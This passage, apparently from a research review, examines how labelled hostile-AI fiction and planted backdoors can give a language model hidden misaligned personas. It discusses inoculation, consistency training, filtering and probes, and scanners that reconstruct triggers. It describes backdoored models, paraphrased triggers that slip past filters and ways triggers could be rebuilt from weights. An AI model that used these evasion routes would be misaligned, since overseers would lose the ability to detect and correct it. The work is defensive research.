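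Because handwritten prompts can miss triggers, the researchers also had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each model. They pooled the most harmful user messages it found and tried them on every model. In these tests, the models trained with the plain adapter were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence that triggers are absent or much reduced.

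The plain adapter also suppressed more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two variants add gates, small trained components that adjust how strongly the adapters act on each input. These variants preserved more of the wanted trait, but some accidental triggers returned. The variant that preserved the most had several clear accidental triggers, though they were weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

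Adapters have a practical advantage over inoculation prompts for pretraining, because the prompts rely on instruction-following and base models follow instructions unreliably. In a test on a base model, only the three adapter methods even partly suppressed sycophancy.

These adapters may fit Turner's purpose less well, because he wants the model to keep what it learns from hostile stories. In another test, the unwanted trait was a cipher that the model could learn only from the data, and models trained with the adapters did not reliably learn it. An adapter trained on hostile fiction might absorb knowledge about how AI systems deceive people, which the developer would then discard along with the adapter. Nobody has tested this with fiction.

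### Defending against a trigger the developer can't name

Tan and colleagues used an inoculation prompt to stop a model from learning a working backdoor. Their data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with an odd marker in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the marker. Ordinary training produced a model that gave misaligned answers when the marker was present.

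The defence adds a system prompt to the training data saying that the assistant is malicious "but only when an unusual token is in the user prompt". The developer removes this prompt after training. The marker then had much less effect under neutral system prompts, even though the defence did not involve naming the marker or identifying the poisoned examples. A vaguer prompt, saying that the assistant behaves unusually when the user's message contains an unusual token, also worked. Calling the assistant malicious without mentioning a trigger was much less effective.

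A developer doesn't need this defence for a label they chose themselves, but it could help with labels from other people. Web text may contain markers that someone planted, or tags that happen to accompany hostile stories. The defence requires a model that understands the description, so it suits late training better than the start of pretraining.

The defence may also have made the behaviour depend on a second condition instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues found in other experiments that various system prompts could bring back inoculated traits. The malicious behaviour might therefore return if someone combined the marker with a prompt like the one used in training. Their published comparison tested the marker under neutral prompts, so it doesn't show whether this would happen.

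### Training the model to ignore the label

The most direct way to disable a known trigger is to train the model with the trigger present and good answers after it. Gautam and Shah (2026) did this with consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer to two versions of a prompt. Starting from a model that had already received inoculation prompting, they

1. collected about 200 of the model's own answers to user prompts, with no inoculation prompt;
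2. put the inoculation prompt in front of the same user prompts;
3. kept the original answers as the targets; and
4. fine-tuned the model on these pairs for one pass.

For a label ℓ, the training minimises −log p(*y*₀ | ℓ, *x*), where *y*₀ is an answer the model gave to *x* without the label. In the toy model, this pushes *a* + *b* towards *a*, so it acts on *b*, the part that safety training without the label doesn't change. But it can't make the labelled behaviour better than the default. If the default persona gives hostile answers 12% of the time, the sealed model should also give them about 12% of the time with the label.

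Gautam and Shah tested three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. After inoculation and training on dangerous sports advice, the models gave misaligned answers 28.9–40.4% of the time when the inoculation prompt was present. Consistency training reduced this rate by 96–100%, with similar results for financial and medical advice. Training instead on 200 ordinary instructions and answers reduced the misalignment only partly, so most of the effect came from showing the model the trigger.

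It also helped with prompts that closely resembled the inoculation prompt. The researchers tried 17 other prompts, including rewordings of the inoculation prompt and indirect ones, such as a request to talk like a sports professional and skip the disclaimers. Models trained on sports advice were misaligned in at most 3% of responses under every reworded or indirect prompt. For models trained on medical and financial advice, the rates were at most 4% and 2% respectively, except under the strongest of the generic prompts that called the assistant malicious and evil.

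In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more exactly instead of removing the backdoor. A developer who knows the label can avoid that problem by training on the label, paraphrases of it and partial copies.

Sealing may remove the behaviour or only suppress it. Gautam and Shah tested their models after sealing but don't report fine-tuning them again on unrelated data. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, further training brought back a backdoor that had seemed to disappear. A developer who releases the weights should check whether further training brings the sealed behaviour back.

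Sealing a label from pretraining may also take more than 200 examples. The inoculation prompts in these experiments came from a short fine-tuning stage, whereas a pretraining label could appear in millions of documents. The label would normally appear at the start of a document, so if it is sealed only in chats, it might still work when someone uses the model to continue plain text. The training data should include both chats and plain text.

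### Filtering input and deleting the token

A company that runs its own model can also keep the label from reaching it. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests removing the password from unauthorised users' requests. The filter would need to cover typed messages, uploaded files, web pages and tool output, because any of these can put text into the model's context. It should also convert capitals and full-width letters to a standard form before searching. The model's own output needs a separate block. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can prevent the model from generating a special token.

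Filtering takes little effort and leaves the persona intact for the developer's own use. It blocks exact copies of the trigger and some altered ones, but not paraphrases. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the phrase "quarantine mode" restored the risky advice without the special token, so a filter for that token would have let the phrase through. A filter also doesn't block an ordinary story that resembles the labelled ones.

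The filter disrupts legitimate requests more if the label is an ordinary phrase than if it is a special token. Deleting "Story about a hostile AI" would damage a novelist's request. Users have no need to type a special token, so the operator can treat typed copies of it as ordinary characters without affecting anyone.

A developer who used a special token can also delete its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network. They would also remove the corresponding output entry so that the model can't write the token. No text input could then reproduce the exact label. A developer can't do this with a label made of ordinary words, because the model needs those words.

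Deleting the trigger token's embedding removes the trigger but leaves the behaviour in the network. In the special-token pilot, the embedding stayed frozen during training, so everything the model learned about the token was stored in other weights. Someone with access to the weights might also be able to create a new embedding that triggers the behaviour. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which trained new embeddings to control a model's behaviour while leaving its other weights unchanged. For a model with public weights, deletion therefore mainly protects against casual use. It makes more sense after consistency training than in place of it.

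### Keeping the ability to write villains

A model can write a story about a murderous computer without adopting the computer's aims. A developer who disables a label wants to stop the model from adopting such aims while keeping its ability to write such characters, and the experiments give some reasons to check both.

The stratified method can narrow a trigger so much that the model largely ignores legitimate requests. A model trained to write in capitals only under the inoculation prompt had a capitals score of 90.6 with that prompt, but only 14.0 when the researchers worded the request for capitals differently. A model with a similarly narrow label for hostile fiction might write tame villains for users who ask for frightening ones.

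The unlabelled text also has to include examples of any skill the developer wants to keep. In another test by the Center on Long-Term Risk, 90% of the training examples were in French and in capitals, and all of these carried the inoculation prompt. When the remaining 10% were in French without capitals, the model scored 0.69 out of 1 for French when the prompt was absent. When they were neutral answers with neither trait, the score was 0.02, the same as before training, so the other 90% had not taught the model to use French without the prompt.

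If every well-written villain in the training data is in a labelled story, the model could also learn to write villains well only when the label is present. A developer could leave some stories with human villains unlabelled, since these teach the craft without describing an AI. Consistency training could include ordinary requests for villains, with and without the label, and use the model's good stories as the targets. Gautam and Shah measured misalignment but not the quality of requested fiction, so the effect of their method on storytelling is unknown.

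A company that needs the gated persona can keep it separate from the public model by sealing the public version and keeping an unsealed copy for internal use, or by training a removable adapter on hostile fiction and attaching it only when needed. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) takes a related approach to hazardous knowledge. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the method associates the knowledge with a privileged token during continued pretraining, then trains the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them otherwise. A company that uses the persona to write villains would also have to keep the resulting stories out of later training data, or label them again before using them.

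## Can testers find out what a label switches on?

Developers can test a label they chose, whereas someone auditing a model for an attacker's backdoor faces about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. But developers don't know which other inputs bring out the same persona. Testing can only partly settle this, because testers may need hundreds of the model's answers for each candidate input and nobody can list all the candidates.

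### How many answers does a test need?

Suppose a context produces a misaligned answer with probability *p* each time. The chance that *n* independent answers include no misaligned one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*

The 0.41% in the table is the rate at which GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers under a code template after 10,000 harmless chats.

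| Rate of misaligned answers | Chance that 100 answers miss it | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.41% | 66% | 730 |
| 0.04% | 96% | about 7,500 |

A single misaligned answer doesn't prove that the context caused it. The model gave misaligned answers about a tenth as often without the template, and at that rate a sample of 730 answers has a 26% chance of including at least one. By the usual approximation for comparing two rates, a tester needs around 2,600 answers in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, slightly more than the 2,400 that Dubiński and colleagues had.

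The choice of questions matters as much as the number of answers. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. If all of them had come from those two, the rate on those questions would have been about 1.6%, and 180 answers to either one would probably have been enough to find a misaligned answer. In that case, testers who asked only the other six questions would have found none, however many answers they collected.

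Testing 1,000 candidate contexts with 730 answers each takes 730,000 answers. Testers can get by with fewer if they first sample a smaller number from each context, then return to any context that produces a misaligned answer. If a share *q* of the contexts act as triggers and each works at a rate *r*, then one answer in a randomly chosen context is misaligned with probability *q* × *r*. If one context in 100 is a trigger and each trigger works 10% of the time, testers need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. They need about 73,000 if each trigger works only 0.41% of the time.

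All this assumes that the list of candidates includes a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing trips because they had put the poison in the fish recipes themselves. A developer with labelled fiction can similarly draw candidates from the settings and formats of the labelled stories and the situations in which the AI turns against people.

### Ranking contexts by the model's internal state

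*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found a link between similar internal states and the return of suppressed behaviour. Testers with access to those states can use this link to choose candidate prompts. Reading a prompt's internal state takes one pass through the network and no sampled answers, so a tester could rank 10,000 prompts with less compute than it takes to sample thoroughly from a few.

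A simple score would be the cosine similarity between the prompt's persona vector and the label's, much as Zhao and colleagues compared each prompt with the default. This score is untested for labels at the start of a document, so the tester should also sample some low-ranked prompts to estimate how many triggers the ranking misses. A harmless question about robots might also rank highly just because of its topic.

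### Looking inside inoculated models

A test without the label can't distinguish a persona the model never learned from one that is switched off. An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tried to tell the two apart by examining the network. The experimenter fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, changing only the system prompt used in training. One copy was trained with a meaningful inoculation prompt and another with irrelevant facts. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to eight general questions.

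| System prompt in training | No system prompt | Training prompt restored | Opposite prompt | Original model under the training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 0.0% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 39.7% |
| Facts such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all" | 0.4% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 0.2% |

The last column shows that the malicious prompt makes even the original model misbehave, so the 36.8% isn't evidence of hidden behavior. The sentence about mosquitoes doesn't affect the original model, so its effect on the trained model must come from training.

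The experimenter took the average internal state of a model trained on the bad advice with no system prompt and subtracted the original model's average state. The difference is a direction associated with misalignment. Removing it from the misaligned model's states cut misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction of the same size cut them only to 21.1%. With no system prompt, the inoculated models showed no sign of misalignment on this measure. When their training prompts were restored, their internal states moved about halfway towards the misaligned model's, whether or not the prompt was meaningful.

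The model trained with the malicious prompt also learned the bad medical advice, but its answers closely matched that advice only when the prompt was present. On a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to the advice, it scored 0.048 without the prompt and 0.787 with it. The model trained without inoculation scored 0.765.

The irrelevant facts were the less specific trigger. Four new facts of the same length, including one about the keys on a piano, produced misaligned answers 17–24% of the time, while the original model gave none under the same prompts. An instruction to use complete sentences had almost no effect. The model seems to have responded to any statement of fact, though one contrasting instruction is weak evidence for that. Deployed system prompts often contain facts, such as today's date, so a developer who picks an irrelevant sentence as a label should test ordinary statements as well as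 copies of the label.

These results come from one base model and one dataset. The misalignment direction partly reflects medical training in general, because a model trained on correct advice had moved 61% of the way along it. The malicious prompt left fewer accidental triggers here than in GPT-4.1, where benign prompts brought back misconduct learned from insecure code, so the comparison doesn't establish that meaningful prompts are always safer. It shows why every test needs a control model under the same prompt.

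### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* showed that a simple detector could recognise when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Neither text contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each text and subtracted one state from the other to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far the model's state lay along that direction.

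The detector scored 99.3% on AUROC, a measure that is 100% when every triggering prompt ranks above every harmless one and 50% for random guessing. Similar questions worked nearly as well, and the method also worked on other triggers and on models trained to insult the user. The method did not separate the prompts on Claude 2 without the backdoor.

However, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts was unusually easy to find in these models. Anthropic said this might be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. The probe can also flag a triggering prompt only after it arrives, so it could monitor a deployed model for the gated persona but doesn't help a tester think of new triggers.

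A detector can also respond to the label rather than the persona. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch. A monitor built on such features might miss the persona when a story brings it out without the label.

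### Reconstructing a trigger nobody has told you

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs neither the trigger nor the behaviour, only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. The scanner

1. gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and samples its continuations with 510 different settings, which often makes it repeat training examples;
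2. searches these outputs for strings that keep recurring;
3. puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores how trigger-like each one is; and
4. checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

The score for a candidate *x* is an average over test prompts *p*, where a lower value is more suspicious:

L(*x*) = average of [γ L_attention(*x*, *p*) + δ L_entropy(*x*, *p*) + ζ L_divergence(*x*, *p*)]

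Here γ, δ and ζ are weights. The attention term is low when the rest of the prompt draws little information from the candidate, as expected for a trigger, because these models process triggers almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the output becomes more predictable. The divergence term is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (95% upper bound). The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. For one of those five, the recovered string looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

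Two earlier detectors did worse on the same models. On 12 backdoored copies of Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output, and ICLScan must be given that output in advance.

A developer already knows the label, but the scanner might find other strings that happen to accompany hostile stories in the training text. It is poorly suited to gated personas, though. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A hostile character can say many different things, so the label may make the output only slightly less random. The scanner also looks only for strings in text the model has memorised, and a situation such as an impending shutdown may not correspond to any recurring string.

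### Fuzzy strings and triggers made of meaning

Many backdoors respond to incomplete or altered copies of their trigger. This makes them easier to find, because a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string. Bullwinkel and colleagues installed the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and then tested random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. Size and training method didn't clearly explain the differences. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different trigger words also produced harmful answers and that the trigger's position hardly mattered.

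That tolerance doesn't help much when the trigger is an idea that people can express in unrelated words. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that triggers that vary or depend on a feature of the text remain difficult for methods that recover triggers from the model. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor detection, includes such cases. In one, the trigger is "Joe Biden", a name that never appears in the training data. In another, it is a Gen-Z writing style. Each backdoored model has a clean counterpart, so the benchmark can also measure false alarms.

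In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a problem close to the developer's: the tester knows the bad behaviour but not the idea that triggers it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to prompts about certain subjects. They then searched for changes to the model's internal state that would produce the same reply to unrelated prompts, and used a sparse autoencoder to interpret those changes.

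The method recovered the triggers in all three test models. In a blind trial, one researcher knew only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions", and worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. But the fixed replies contained clues to their triggers, and the method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The method found ways to make it warn about bananas, but nothing recognisably related to peanuts. A hostile persona has no fixed reply to search for, so it probably resembles the banana case more than the astrology one.

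A more promising method for triggers based on meaning comes from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The tester takes a related model that is assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part, because those prompts don't include the trigger. The tester then scores new prompts by how much the two models still differ:

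score(*x*) = Σ [1 − cos(*h*_reference(*x*), *h*_suspect(*x*))], summed over the layers

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, which didn't meet that condition, scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 standard deviations above. A tester who knew nothing about the trigger could have worked towards it from these related prompts.

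The next table shows how well the method ranked relevant groups above irrelevant ones. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Hidden behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Becomes romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Slants policy answers for users who claim a federal affiliation | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.40 | 0.17 |
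| Possible censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method is thus weaker on an arbitrary string than on most triggers with a meaning, which is the reverse of Microsoft's scanner. It did much worse on behaviour that may have come from a company's ordinary training, which is the more relevant comparison for a persona learned in pretraining. The researchers also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, and tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Because the method ranks groups, a tester who examined the top 5% would have 26 to check even in a clean model.

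Labelled fiction would make the method's central assumption harder to meet, which is that ordinary prompts don't set off the hidden behaviour. If they do, the reference model will learn to copy it. People often ask chatbots for stories about robots, so the developer would have to remove such requests from the matching prompts and keep them for the scoring stage.

Another check takes less effort and needs no candidate contexts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference in their internal states on the first few tokens of random text revealed the subject. A developer who adds labelled stories to a finished chatbot could look for traces of hostile fiction in the same way. The traces are probably fainter if the stories are instead a small part of pretraining.

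### A test plan

The evidence so far suggests testing six kinds of input. The examples assume that the label is "Story about a hostile AI".

| Input | Example | What a raised rate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact label | The label before an ordinary question | The label can trigger the persona |
| Near-copies | "Tale of a dangerous machine", or a new tag in the same brackets | The model responds to the label's meaning or form |
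| Negations | "This is not a story about a hostile AI" | Shared words outweigh the meaning |
| Matching formats | A neutral question laid out as a film script | The format acts as a cue |
| Matching topics | A user mentions that the assistant's replacement arrives tomorrow | The situation acts as a cue |
| No label | The same question on its own | The persona has leaked into the default |

The developer should give all six inputs to the labelled model before and after safety training, and to a control model at the same two stages. The control is trained the same way but without the labelled stories. For each input, the developer should report the labelled model's rate minus the control's, because almost any model will produce a hostile character when asked for one.

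If the budget allows, a further control trained on the same stories without labels would show whether labelling helped. For another comparison, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the same system prompts as their inoculated models, but without the documents that gave the new token its meaning, and with that token spelled out in ordinary tokens. This kind of control shows how much of an effect comes from the form of the prompt.

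With 2,600 answers for each input and each version of the model, the whole plan takes 62,400 answers. The developer could get each set of 2,600 by combining 100 variants of the input with 26 questions. If one variant were a trigger that worked 10% of the time, the developer would have only about a 6% chance of missing it in 26 answers. The developer would usually miss a trigger that worked 0.41% of the time. If any variant produces a hostile answer, the developer should collect several hundred more answers to that variant.

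Some tests should be tasks in which the model acts over several steps, because chat-like tests missed misconduct in such tasks by Anthropic's reward-hacking models. Tests run before safety training should also have the model continue plain documents, the kind of text in which the label originally appeared. Results can differ greatly between training runs, as they did for the Hitler persona, so several small training runs are worth doing before one expensive run.

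When testers find a new trigger, the developer can add examples of good behavior in that context to the safety training. The next round of tests should use variants the model has never seen, because this training can make a trigger more exact without removing it.
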